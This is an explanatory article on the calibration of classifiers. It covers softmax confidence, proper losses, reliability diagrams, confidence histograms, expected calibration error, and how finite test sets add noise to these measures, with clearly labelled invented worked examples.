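# Overconfidence in neural classifiers and linear models: what reliability diagrams and softmax histograms show, and why finite data causes it

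## What does it mean for a classifier's confidence to be calibrated?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as an email into spam or not spam, or a scan into one of several diagnoses. Most classifiers also assign a probability to each class, and people act on those probabilities. For example, a hospital might accept the model's reading of an image when the probability is 99% and send less certain images to a physician. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga et al., 2021) gives this use as a reason to care about calibration. The hospital's rule works only if the classifier is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. Of the predictions it makes with 99% probability, about 99 in 100 should be correct. If only 90 are, the classifier is overconfident, and the hospital accepts ten wrong readings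 in every hundred where it expected one.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

A typical classifier reaches its probabilities in two steps. It first computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function named softmax then turns the list of logits into probabilities, by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. For class k out of K classes with logits z₁ to z_K:

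p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The softmax outputs are all positive and sum to one. The class with the largest logit is the predicted class, and its probability is the confidence. This usage follows *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which made calibration prominent in deep learning.

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1. These sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The table gives the same calculation with every logit halved and with every logit doubled.

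| Logits | Probabilities | Predicted class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51, 0.31, 0.19 | first | 0.51 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | first | 0.67 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | first | 0.87 |

Adding the same number to every logit would leave the probabilities unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in the division, but multiplying every logit by the same number does change them. The order of the classes is the same in all three rows, so the predicted class is too, while the confidence rises from about a half to nearly nine tenths. Two classifiers can therefore agree on every answer and still differ widely in confidence, because training gave one of them larger logits.

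### Linear models and neural networks

The simplest logits are weighted sums, as in logistic regression, the standard linear model for two classes. Its input is a list of numbers x₁ to x_d, called features, such as the word counts in an email or a patient's blood pressure and age. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, the bias, to get a single logit z. The probability of class 1 is then σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which is softmax with the other class's logit fixed at zero. A logit of 2 gives 0.88 and a logit of 4 gives 0.98. Doubling all the weights and the bias doubles z, which moves every probability further from one half without changing any predicted class.

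With more than two classes, each class has its own weights and bias. *Softmax Regression*, in the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives an example with four-pixel images and three classes, which takes twelve weights and three biases.

A neural network first computes new features h from the raw input, through one or more layers whose weights also come from training, and then applies softmax to a weighted sum of h. The University of Notre Dame's course notes *Feedforward Neural Networks* (2016) give this last step as y = softmax(Wh + b). The last step is therefore itself a linear model, but it uses features the network has learned, whereas logistic regression uses features someone chose. Learning its own features, often with millions of adjustable weights, makes a neural network far more flexible.

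### Defining calibration

For two classes the formal definition is short. Let X be a random input, Y its class (1 or 0), and f(X) the model's probability for class 1. The model is calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p for every value p that the model gives.

A binary classifier is calibrated if, among all the inputs to which it assigns probability p of belonging to class 1, a fraction p do belong to class 1. This can't be checked from a single case. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, use the example of a meteorologist who forecasts a 0.7 chance of rain. We can't tell from that day's weather whether 0.7 was right, but we can count how often it rained over all the days with that forecast.

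With many classes, research on neural networks mostly uses a definition that looks only at the predicted class. Write Ŷ for that class and P̂ for its confidence. Guo and colleagues require that

P(Y = Ŷ | P̂ = p) = p for every p,

so that out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. This version usually goes by the name of confidence calibration.

The two definitions pool different cases, so they can disagree even with two classes. Suppose a spam filter gives a spam probability of 0.8 to 100 emails, of which 70 are spam, and 0.2 to another 100, of which 10 are spam. Neither probability matches the actual share of spam. But the filter's confidence is 0.8 for all 200 emails, since a spam probability of 0.2 is a confidence of 0.8 in "not spam". It classifies 70 emails correctly in the first group and 90 in the second, so its accuracy is 160 out of 200, or exactly 0.8. The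 filter therefore meets the second definition but not the first. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021), a widely read survey, treats the definitions as equivalent for two classes. *Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) correctly lists confidence calibration as strictly weaker, as this example shows.

With more classes, the pooling can hide larger errors. Gupta and Ramdas describe two equally common types of patient. The model predicts a different disease for each type, both with confidence 0.6. The prediction is right 20% of the time for the first type and always right for the second. Accuracy averages 0.6, so the model is confidence calibrated, yet its confidence is badly wrong for every patient. They found a milder form of this in a real network, a ResNet-50 trained to sort small photographs into ten classes. Among predictions with confidence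 between 0.5 and 0.6, accuracy almost perfectly matched the average confidence of about 0.545. But among these predictions, accuracy was only about 0.2 when the network predicted one class and about 0.9 when it predicted another.

A stricter definition requires the whole list of predicted probabilities to match the frequencies of all the classes. Gupta and Ramdas consider this infeasible to achieve or even verify once there are four or five classes, because too few inputs share the same list. Confidence calibration needs only one number per prediction, which is largely why it became the usual measure. However, it averages over classes, so a classifier with a good result can still be poorly calibrated for a particular class.

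### Overconfidence and underconfidence

Calibration can fail in two directions. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, put a sign on the failure. For a two-class model and a probability p above one half, they define the calibration error at level p as

Δ_p = p − P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p).

If the model gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and the true rate is 0.8, the error is +0.1 and the model is overconfident at that level. A negative error means the model is underconfident, or right more often than its probabilities imply. The signs flip when p is below one half, because a probability of 0.1 for class 1 is a confidence of 0.9 in class 0. With more than two classes, the same definition applies, but confidence replaces p and the rate of correct predictions replaces the rate of class 1.

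Calibration has to be checked at each level of confidence, because a model can be overconfident at 0.95 and underconfident at 0.6, and its average confidence may still match its overall accuracy. The usual single-number summary, expected calibration error, avoids this particular cancellation by averaging the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy over levels of confidence.

### Calibration is not accuracy

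The easiest way for a classifier to be calibrated is to ignore the input and always predict the base rate, which is the overall frequency of the class. Suppose 5% of scans show a tumour, and a model gives every scan a tumour probability of 5%. All the scans fall into one group, and 5% of that group have tumours, so the definition holds exactly. The model's top class is also calibrated, since it is always "no tumour" with confidence 0.95 and is right 95% of the time. But the model is useless because it cannot distinguish one patient from another. This can happen because, as Höltgen (2026) explains in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, calibrated predictions show how many events in a set will occur, but not which ones.

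What the base-rate predictor lacks is sharpness, meaning predictions that separate cases with different outcomes. For squared error, the average of (Y − f(X))², *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives an exact account of how the two properties combine:

squared error = variance of Y − sharpness + lack of calibration.

Sharpness here is the variance of the true rates across the different predictions, and calibration error is the average squared gap between prediction and true rate. Suppose it rains on half of all days. A forecaster who always predicts 0.5 has no sharpness, no calibration error, and a squared error of 0.25. Another forecaster predicts 0.95 on half the days and 0.05 on the others, when the true rates are 0.9 and 0.1. This forecaster is overconfident, with a calibration error of 0.0025, but has a sharpness of 0.16, which lowers the squared error to 0.25 + 0.0025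 − 0.16 = 0.0925.

The overconfident forecaster is more useful for deciding whether to carry an umbrella. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) makes a similar point with a forecaster who is nearly always certain and correct but slightly miscalibrated on the remaining days. Whatever the decision and its payoffs, acting on those forecasts does at least as well on average as acting on a constant, perfectly calibrated 50%. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on a finite sample, a predictor that always gives the base rate can get a lower calibration error than one that gives the true probability of every event. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that a predictor is good unless its accuracy is also known.

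High accuracy doesn't guarantee calibration. Doubling the logits of a calibrated classifier makes it overconfident without changing its accuracy.

### Cross-entropy loss and the true probability

Training a classifier means choosing weights that make the loss, a measure of error, small on a set of labelled examples called the training data. Test data are other examples from the same source that were not used for training. Calibration, like accuracy, refers to the classifier's predictions on the test data.

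Classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy loss, also known as negative log-likelihood or log-loss. The loss for one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct class, and the overall loss is the average over examples. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9, 0.69 when it is 0.5, and 4.61 when it is 0.01, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

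It may not be obvious why this should lead to honest probabilities, since on any single example the loss is lowest when the model gives the correct class a probability of 1. The answer lies in the average. Suppose that inputs of a certain kind belong to class 1 with true probability 0.8. If the model gives them the probability p, its expected loss is

−0.8 ln(p) − 0.2 ln(1 − p).

When the true probability is 0.8, the expected cross-entropy is 0.59 at p = 0.6, 0.50 at p = 0.8, 0.64 at p = 0.95 and 0.93 at p = 0.99. The slope of the curve is (p − 0.8)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative below 0.8 and positive above it, so the minimum is at the true probability. A loss whose expected value is lowest at the true probability is called a proper loss. Squared error is also proper, but the absolute difference between p and the label is not. For the same inputs, its expected value is 0.8 − 0.6p, which keeps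 falling until p reaches 1, so training on it would push the model into overconfidence.

The standard argument for why training should give calibrated models assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted model. With unlimited data, the average loss on the training examples equals the expected loss. An unrestricted model can give each input its own probability, regardless of what it gives to any other input. Minimising the expected loss then splits into a separate problem for each input, like the one above, and the solution to each is the true probability. True probabilities are calibrated because, among all the inputs whose true probability is 0.8, 80% belong to the class.

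Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that, for losses with a single minimum such as cross-entropy, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs would lower the expected loss. Relabelling means replacing every 0.9 with some other number, every 0.6 with another, and so on, without looking at the inputs again. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) define calibration error as the amount of loss that the best relabelling would remove.

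Silva Filho and colleagues give a small worked example. A three-class model assigns the probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0 to four inputs, but only three of them belong to the first class. It assigns 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to six other inputs, and only one of those belongs to the first class. The average cross-entropy is 1.12. Replacing each group's probabilities with the class frequencies observed in that group lowers the loss to 0.83, so 0.29 of the original loss was due to miscalibration. The remaining 0.83 comes from giving identical probabilities to inputs of different classes, and changing the probabilities assigned to each group cannot reduce it.

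### Two conditions that fail in practice

The standard argument that a proper loss produces a calibrated model assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted model, which real training doesn't have. Minderer and colleagues write that a model trained with a proper loss can still be poorly calibrated because of overfitting and model mismatch.

When data is limited, a model can lower its average loss on the training examples without lowering its expected loss. An input whose true probability is 0.8 may appear only once in the training set, with one label. The loss on that example is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives that label, so the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1. The true probability of 0.8 can't be recovered from a single label. Błasiok and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that training minimises the expected loss directly, which they consider reasonable when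 examples are plentiful. The assumption is questionable when examples are scarce.

A restricted model can be miscalibrated even with unlimited data. Logistic regression on a single feature gives a probability that only rises or only falls as the feature grows, so it can't reproduce the pattern of an illness whose risk is high at both very low and very high body temperatures. Błasiok and colleagues point out that the best fit within a restricted family of models need not be calibrated, even when another model in the family is.

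Fixing one condition tends to make the other harder to meet. Adding features or layers loosens the restriction, but the same number of examples then has to determine many more weights.

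## What do a reliability diagram and a confidence histogram show?

Calibration is defined in terms of the accuracy among predictions with confidence exactly p. But two predictions in a test set rarely have the same confidence, so the accuracy at any one value is usually computed from a single prediction.

A reliability diagram groups predictions with similar confidences and plots each group's accuracy against its average confidence. A confidence histogram, also called a softmax histogram, plots the number of predictions in each group.

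### Building the two plots

The standard recipe in machine learning follows Guo and colleagues:

1. Run the trained classifier on labelled examples that were not in its training data. For each example, record the confidence and whether the predicted class was correct.
2. Cut the range from 0 to 1 into M intervals of equal width, known as bins, and put each prediction in the bin that contains its confidence. With ten bins, a prediction with confidence 0.87 goes in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9.
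3. In each bin, compute the accuracy (correct predictions divided by all predictions) and the mean confidence.
4. Draw one point or bar per bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Add the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where the two are equal.
5. Beside this diagram, or above it, draw a bar chart of the number of predictions in each bin.

The first step matters because a flexible model can get nearly every training example right. On those examples, a confidence of 0.99 would look justified regardless of the model's accuracy on new inputs.

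In the fourth step, some people plot each bin at its midpoint and others at its average forecast, as *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) describes. The average is safer because predictions can cluster near one end of a bin. If every prediction between 0.9 and 1 has confidence 0.99, the midpoint of 0.95 understates the model's confidence by 0.04.

In symbols, let B_m be the set of predictions in bin m, |B_m| their number, and n the total number of predictions. Then

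acc(B_m) = (number of correct predictions in B_m) / |B_m|

conf(B_m) = (sum of the confidences in B_m) / |B_m|

Two common metrics each summarize the diagram in a single number. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between accuracy and confidence across bins, weighted by each bin's share of the predictions. Maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest absolute gap in any bin.

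ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

MCE = max_m |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Papers usually credit both measures to Pakdaman Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht (2015), in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*. Their version is for two-class problems. It uses ten bins and compares the predicted probability of the positive class with the fraction of positive examples. Guo and colleagues instead compare the confidence in the predicted class with accuracy. The two versions can give different values for the same predictions. The spam filter described earlier, whose errors cancel when its two groups of emails are pooled, has an ECE of 0.10 by the first version and zero by the second.

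### An example with 1,000 predictions

The following numbers are invented. A linear model and a neural network each classify the same 1,000 held-out inputs into two classes. With two classes, the confidence in the predicted class can't be below 0.5, so only the upper five of ten bins contain inputs.

**Linear model (invented data)**

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
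|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 108 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 200 | 0.65 | 128 | 0.64 | 0.01 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 200 | 0.75 | 148 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 200 | 0.85 | 168 | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 200 | 0.95 | 188 | 0.94 | 0.01 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.75 | 740 | 0.74 | 0.01 |

**Neural network (invented data)**

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
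|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 30 | 0.65 | 17 | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 50 | 0.75 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 100 | 0.85 | 65 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 800 | 0.99 | 688 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.945 | 810 | 0.81 | 0.135 |

The linear model's diagram runs just under the diagonal, and its histogram is flat, with 200 predictions in every bar. Every gap is 0.01, so its ECE and MCE are both 0.01. The network's points all lie further below the diagonal, and its histogram has one tall bar at the right-hand end. Its ECE is

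0.02 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 0.083 + 0.05 × 0.15 + 0.10 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.13 = 0.135.

*Calibration of Neural Networks* (Vasilev and D'yakonov, 2023) rearranges the same sum to count predictions. Adding up the confidences in a bin gives the number of correct answers they imply, and subtracting the actual number gives the shortfall. In the network's top bin, the shortfall is 792 − 688 = 104. The other four bins add 31, for a total shortfall of 135 correct answers per 1,000 predictions.

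The network is more accurate than the linear model, with 81% of its answers correct compared with 74%, but it is also much more overconfident. Someone who accepted only its 800 predictions with confidence above 0.9 would expect 8 errors but get 112.

### What each plot leaves out

A reliability diagram doesn't show how many predictions are in each bin. Suppose a second network has the same mean confidence and accuracy as the first in every bin, but its bins hold 800, 60, 50, 40 and 50 predictions, from the lowest confidence to the highest. The two networks' diagrams are identical. But most of the second network's predictions are in the lowest-confidence bin, where the gap is only 0.05, so its ECE is 0.067, half that of the first. Averaging the five visible gaps by eye would give about 0.12, which isn't the ECE of either network.

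The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that maximum calibration error (MCE) can be read off a reliability diagram but expected calibration error (ECE) can't. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) attributes most of the difficulty of reading these diagrams to the uneven distribution of forecasts and the choice of bins. Moving the bin edges can change the diagram considerably, and the accuracy measured in a bin with few predictions is uncertain.

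The confidence histogram has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show which predictions are correct. An overconfident model produces a tall bar near 1, but we should also expect one from a good model on an easy task, such as telling printed zeros from printed ones. If the inputs were easier, the network could produce the same histogram, with 800 predictions at 0.99, but get 11, 20, 37, 85 and 792 answers right in the five bins. Its accuracy would then be 94.5% and its ECE about 0.001.

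One way to improve the histogram is to draw separate bars for correct and incorrect predictions, as *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) does. In the invented example, the linear model makes 260 errors, but only 12 of them have confidence above 0.9. The network makes fewer errors, 190, but 112 of them have confidence above 0.9, which is high enough that a user would trust them. On the easier task, the network would make only 8 errors with confidence above 0.9.

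### Comparing mean confidence with accuracy

A simpler way to combine the two plots is to draw vertical lines on the histogram at the mean confidence and the overall accuracy. For the network, the lines are at 0.945 and 0.81. For the linear model, they nearly coincide, at 0.75 and 0.74. On the easier task, both of the network's lines would be at 0.945, and the tall bar would be no cause for concern.

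In both invented models the distance between the lines equals the ECE. The reason is that the overall difference is the same weighted sum as the ECE, but without the absolute values:

mean confidence − accuracy = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × (conf(B_m) − acc(B_m)).

The distance between the lines equals the ECE when every gap has the same sign. When the signs differ, positive and negative gaps offset each other in the overall difference but add up in the ECE, so the distance is smaller than the ECE and can be far smaller.

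Suppose a model makes 500 predictions with confidence 0.65, of which 375 are correct, and 500 with confidence 0.95, of which 425 are correct. Its mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.80. But it is underconfident by 0.10 in the first group and overconfident by 0.10 in the second, so its ECE is 0.10.

Unlike ECE, the overall difference has a sign. An ECE of 0.10 could come from a model that is overconfident everywhere, underconfident everywhere, or a mixture of the two, and the reliability diagram shows which.

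### Overconfidence, underconfidence and mixed errors

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence in the predicted class. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Rescaling the logits of a calibrated two-class model changes both the reliability diagram and the confidence histogram. In this example, the model initially makes predictions at confidence 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, with accuracy equal to confidence. The table gives the confidences after doubling or halving every logit.

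| Accuracy | Original confidence | Logits doubled | Logits halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Scaling the logits doesn't change the answers, so each point keeps its height. Doubling the logits moves the points to the right, below the diagonal, and moves the histogram towards 1. Halving them moves the points to the left, above the diagonal, and moves the histogram towards 0.5. With the doubled logits, the gap is 0.09 at both ends and 0.15 in the middle, so this kind of overconfidence appears as a sag below the diagonal. The gap narrows at the high end because confidence can't exceed 1.

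When a model is underconfident at some confidence levels and overconfident at others, the points cross the diagonal. In the example with groups at 0.65 and 0.95, the points are at (0.65, 0.75) and (0.95, 0.85), and the line through them is much flatter than the diagonal. The model's confidence differs more between easy and hard cases than its accuracy does. If the line is steeper than the diagonal, lying below it at low confidence and above it at high confidence, the model's confidence differs too little between those cases. Comparing mean confidence with overall accuracy doesn't reveal either pattern.

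The size of a gap on the diagram can also mislead, because the same gap is a larger multiple of the implied error rate when confidence is higher. In the invented network, the largest gap is 0.20, in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where the confidence implies an error rate of 15% and the actual rate is 35%, a little over twice as high. The top bin has a smaller gap, 0.13, but its implied error rate is 1% and its actual rate is 14%, which is 14 times as high. The 0.8 to 0.9 bin is the worst by MCE, but the top bin is the greater risk for a user who relies on confident predictions.

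Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, object that ECE counts a gap of 0.05 the same at confidence 0.55 as at 0.95. They propose the calibrated size ratio, which is an average over all predictions in which each wrong prediction contributes 1/(1 − confidence) and each correct one contributes zero. If a model is calibrated, a fraction 1 − c of its predictions at confidence c are wrong and each of them contributes 1/(1 − c), so the average is 1. Computed from each bin's mean confidence, the ratio is about 1.07 for the invented linear model and 11.6 for the network. A ratio of 11.6 means that a calibrated model would need a test set 11.6 times as large to produce errors like these by chance.

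They also prove that a model can have an ECE below 1/n and an arbitrarily large ratio, because one wrong answer with confidence close enough to 1 is enough. A low ECE therefore guarantees little about the most confident predictions. This sensitivity to a single error is also a weakness of the ratio. In a set of 1,000 predictions, one error at confidence 0.9999 adds 10 to the ratio, so one mislabelled test example could make a good model look dangerous.

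### Plots of a single class's probability

Many two-class plots use the probability of one fixed class, such as "spam" or "rain", instead of the confidence in the predicted class used so far. The horizontal axis then covers the whole range from 0 to 1, and the vertical axis shows the fraction of inputs that belong to that class. Both versions are called reliability diagrams, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning* advises readers to check the axis labels.

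To redraw the invented network's histogram this way, suppose that in each bin it predicts class 1 for half the inputs and class 0 for the rest, with the same accuracy for both. Its 800 predictions at confidence 0.99 become 400 with a class-1 probability of 0.99 and 400 with a class-1 probability of 0.01. Over ten bins from 0 to 1, the histogram has bars of 400, 50, 25, 15, 10, 10, 15, 25, 50 and 400, the U shape typical of extreme probabilities. Folding it at 0.5, so that 0.01 lands on 0.99, gives back the single tall bar of the confidence histogram. The linear model's histogram has 100 predictions in each of the ten bins and is flat in both versions.

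Plotting the class-1 probability also changes the reliability diagram. An overconfident model gives a curve that is too flat, above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. For example, 14% of inputs with a class-1 probability of 0.01 belong to class 1, so that point lies above the diagonal. At a probability of 0.99, 86% do, so that point lies below it. Both points show the same overconfidence. An underconfident model gives an S-shaped curve, below the diagonal on the left and above it on the right.

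*Comparison of Calibration of Classifiers*, an example by Metzen in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, shows both patterns on artificial data. Metzen trained four classifiers on 100 examples and tested them on 99,900. One was naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent within each class. Two of the twenty features were combinations of two others, so naive Bayes in effect counted the same evidence twice. Its predictions clustered near 0 and 1 in the histogram, and it was overconfident. Another was a linear support vector machine, whose scores are not probabilities. Metzen rescaled these scores to fill the range from 0 to 1, which gave an underconfident, S-shaped curve. The naive Bayes result is the less stable of the two, and Metzen warns that its curve can change a great deal when the artificial data are generated again.

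With more than two classes, a histogram of one class's probability can be lopsided for reasons unrelated to confidence. If ten classes are equally common and a model is always certain and always right, 90% of its probabilities for any one class are 0 and 10% are 1. The bar at 0 is taller because most examples belong to other classes. For the same model, a histogram of confidence in the predicted class has a single bar at 1. Separate reliability diagrams for each class reveal errors that the pooled diagram averages away, but Vasilev and D'yakonov consider them impractical for a dataset with a thousand classes.

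The curve for one class can also lie mostly on one side of the diagonal. The model then gives that class too much probability, or too little, which is a bias and differs from overconfidence. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) found this kind of bias in 17,338 same-day forecasts from 42 places. The average forecast probability of rain was 0.232, but it rained only 18% of the time. When the forecast was 0.2, it rained 5.5% of the time. That point is well below the diagonal, but the forecast was underconfident, because a 0.2 chance of rain is a 0.8 chance of dry weather, and it stayed dry 94.5% of the time.

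The same data show why the number of forecasts at each point matters. Forecasts from 0.4 to 0.9 were well calibrated and make up six of the eleven points on the diagram, but they account for only 19% of the forecasts. Forecasts of 0.2 account for 28%, and their error contributes 0.041 to the overall difference of 0.052. Bickel and Kim shaded the diagram to show how often each forecast was made, so a reader can see that the worst-calibrated part of the curve also has the most forecasts.

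A U-shaped histogram of class probabilities is easy to confuse with a U-shaped rank histogram, which weather forecasters use to check ensemble forecasts. An ensemble forecast is a set of predictions for the same quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, from many runs of a weather model. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) describes the rank histogram, which counts how often the observed value ranks lowest, second lowest and so on among those predictions. A U shape in this plot means that the observed value falls near or beyond the edges of the ensemble too often, a sign that the ensemble is too narrow. In a histogram of class probabilities, a U shape means only that the probabilities are extreme, and they may still be correct.

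### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Reliability diagrams come from meteorology. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau published the data for one as a table. He sorted 85 rain forecasts into five bins by probability and listed how often it had rained in each. The frequency rose from 0.07 in the lowest bin to 0.50 in the highest, where the forecasts had been between 0.80 and 1. Brier concluded that the forecaster could tell wetter days from drier ones but needed to adjust the probability scale. He added that even when forecasts and frequencies agree well, judging how useful the forecasts are also requires knowing how often the forecaster used each bin.

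Later work on the reliability diagram often cites Murphy and Winkler's *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), which reported that American weather forecasters could produce reliable probabilities.

In *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) put Brier's two requirements into mathematical form. They describe a forecaster by how often it gives the probability x, written ν(x), and how often it rains when the forecast is x, written ρ(x). The histogram shows ν(x) and the reliability diagram shows ρ(x). A forecaster is calibrated when ρ(x) = x for every forecast in use. The product ν(x)ρ(x) is the share of all days on which the forecast was x and it rained. In the invented network, the same product for the top bin is 0.80 × 0.86 = 0.688, or 688 correct predictions in 1,000. Apart from the detail lost inside bins, the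 two plots together give the frequency of every combination of confidence and correctness, which neither plot gives alone.

DeGroot and Fienberg used the first function to rank forecasters who are equally well calibrated. Roughly, the better forecaster's probabilities are spread further towards 0 and 1. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) gives an extreme example with two perfectly calibrated rain forecasters, one who always announces 0% or 100% and one who announces 50% every day. All their points lie on the diagonal, and only the histogram shows how the two differ.

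Meteorologists have often shown the reliability diagram and the histogram in one figure. Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, drew the histogram as an inset in the reliability diagram and marked the average forecast and the average outcome with small triangles on the axes. The triangles showed that these seasonal forecasts gave too little probability to warm and wet conditions, which was their main fault. Wilks also left out any point based on fewer than ten forecasts.

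Machine learning researchers adopted the reliability diagram. Guo and colleagues, who cite DeGroot and Fienberg for it, printed confidence histograms above their diagrams of two image-recognition networks. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, most later papers left out the histograms.

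## How much of a visible gap is sampling noise?

A reliability diagram comes from a finite test set, so its points would move with another test set of the same size. Even a perfectly calibrated model would almost never have every point on the diagonal. How far a point moves by chance depends mainly on how many predictions are in its bin.

### The standard error of a bin

Suppose a bin holds m predictions, each with probability p of being correct, independently of the others. Count a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Each count then has variance p(1 − p), and the variances of independent counts add, so the number of correct predictions has variance mp(1 − p). Accuracy is this number divided by m, which divides the variance by m². The square root of the result is the standard error of the bin's accuracy:

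SE = √(p(1 − p)/m)

If a bin holds 25 predictions with confidence 0.8, the standard error of its accuracy is 0.08, so a calibrated model could easily show an accuracy of 0.72 or 0.88 there. With 800 predictions at 0.99, the standard error is about 0.0035. Halving the standard error takes four times as many predictions.

The table shows the formula's results for the invented neural network with 1,000 predictions. Here p equals the confidence, as it would if the network were calibrated.

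| Mean confidence | Predictions | Standard error | Measured gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 20 | 0.111 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| 0.65 | 30 | 0.087 | 0.08 | 1.0 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 0.061 | 0.15 | 2.4 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 0.036 | 0.20 | 5.6 |
| 0.99 | 800 | 0.0035 | 0.13 | 37 |

Chance could easily explain the gaps in the two lowest bins, but not the gap in the top bin, even though that gap is smaller than the one in the next bin down. For the linear model, with 200 predictions in every bin, the standard error falls from 0.035 in the lowest bin to 0.015 in the highest, so the gap of 0.01 is less than one standard error in every bin.

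A single point off the diagonal is weak evidence of miscalibration, even if it is two standard errors away. In a diagram with ten bins, a calibrated model has about a 40% chance of at least one point at least that far away. This noise affects maximum calibration error most, because the largest gap is often in the bin with the fewest samples.

### Why a calibrated model has an ECE above zero

ECE averages the sizes of the gaps, so chance gaps above and below the diagonal add up instead of cancelling. A gap caused only by noise has an average size of about 0.8 times its standard error (exactly √(2/π) times for a normal distribution). For a calibrated model with the linear model's five bins of 200, the standard errors average 0.028, so its measured ECE would average about 0.022 and typically fall between 0.015 and 0.03. The linear model's measured ECE of 0.01 is below that range, so it is no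 evidence of miscalibration. The model may still be slightly miscalibrated, since a true error of 0.01 would be hard to detect with this much noise.

The same calculation for the network's histogram gives a chance level of about 0.011. Its measured ECE is 0.135, twelve times as high.

Adding bins raises the chance level, because each bin then has fewer predictions. With 50 bins of 20 predictions, a calibrated model like the linear one would have an ECE of about 0.07. If every prediction had its own bin, its ECE would be about 0.33. Lowering the chance level to 0.005 with five bins would take 20,000 predictions.

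*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2020) measured this bias by comparing the measured ECE of simulated models with their known true calibration error. The models' confidences followed the pattern of real image classifiers. The upward bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. The paper also examined how large a test set must be to detect miscalibration if a calibrated model may fail the test only 5% of the time. Detecting an error of 2% took more than 10,000 predictions. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably.

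### Wide bins hide errors

Using very few bins keeps the noise low but biases the measured gap downward, because opposite errors within a bin cancel. Suppose a bin from 0.8 to 0.9 contains 100 predictions at 0.82, of which 87 are correct, and 100 at 0.88, of which 83 are correct. The model is underconfident by 0.05 in the first group and overconfident by 0.05 in the second. The bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so its gap is zero.

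Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that, with unlimited data, the binned calibration error never exceeds the true one. For any set of bins, they constructed a case where the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested a real network, VGG16, after recalibrating it on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Its measured calibration error was about 0.02 with fifteen bins and at least twice that with finer bins.

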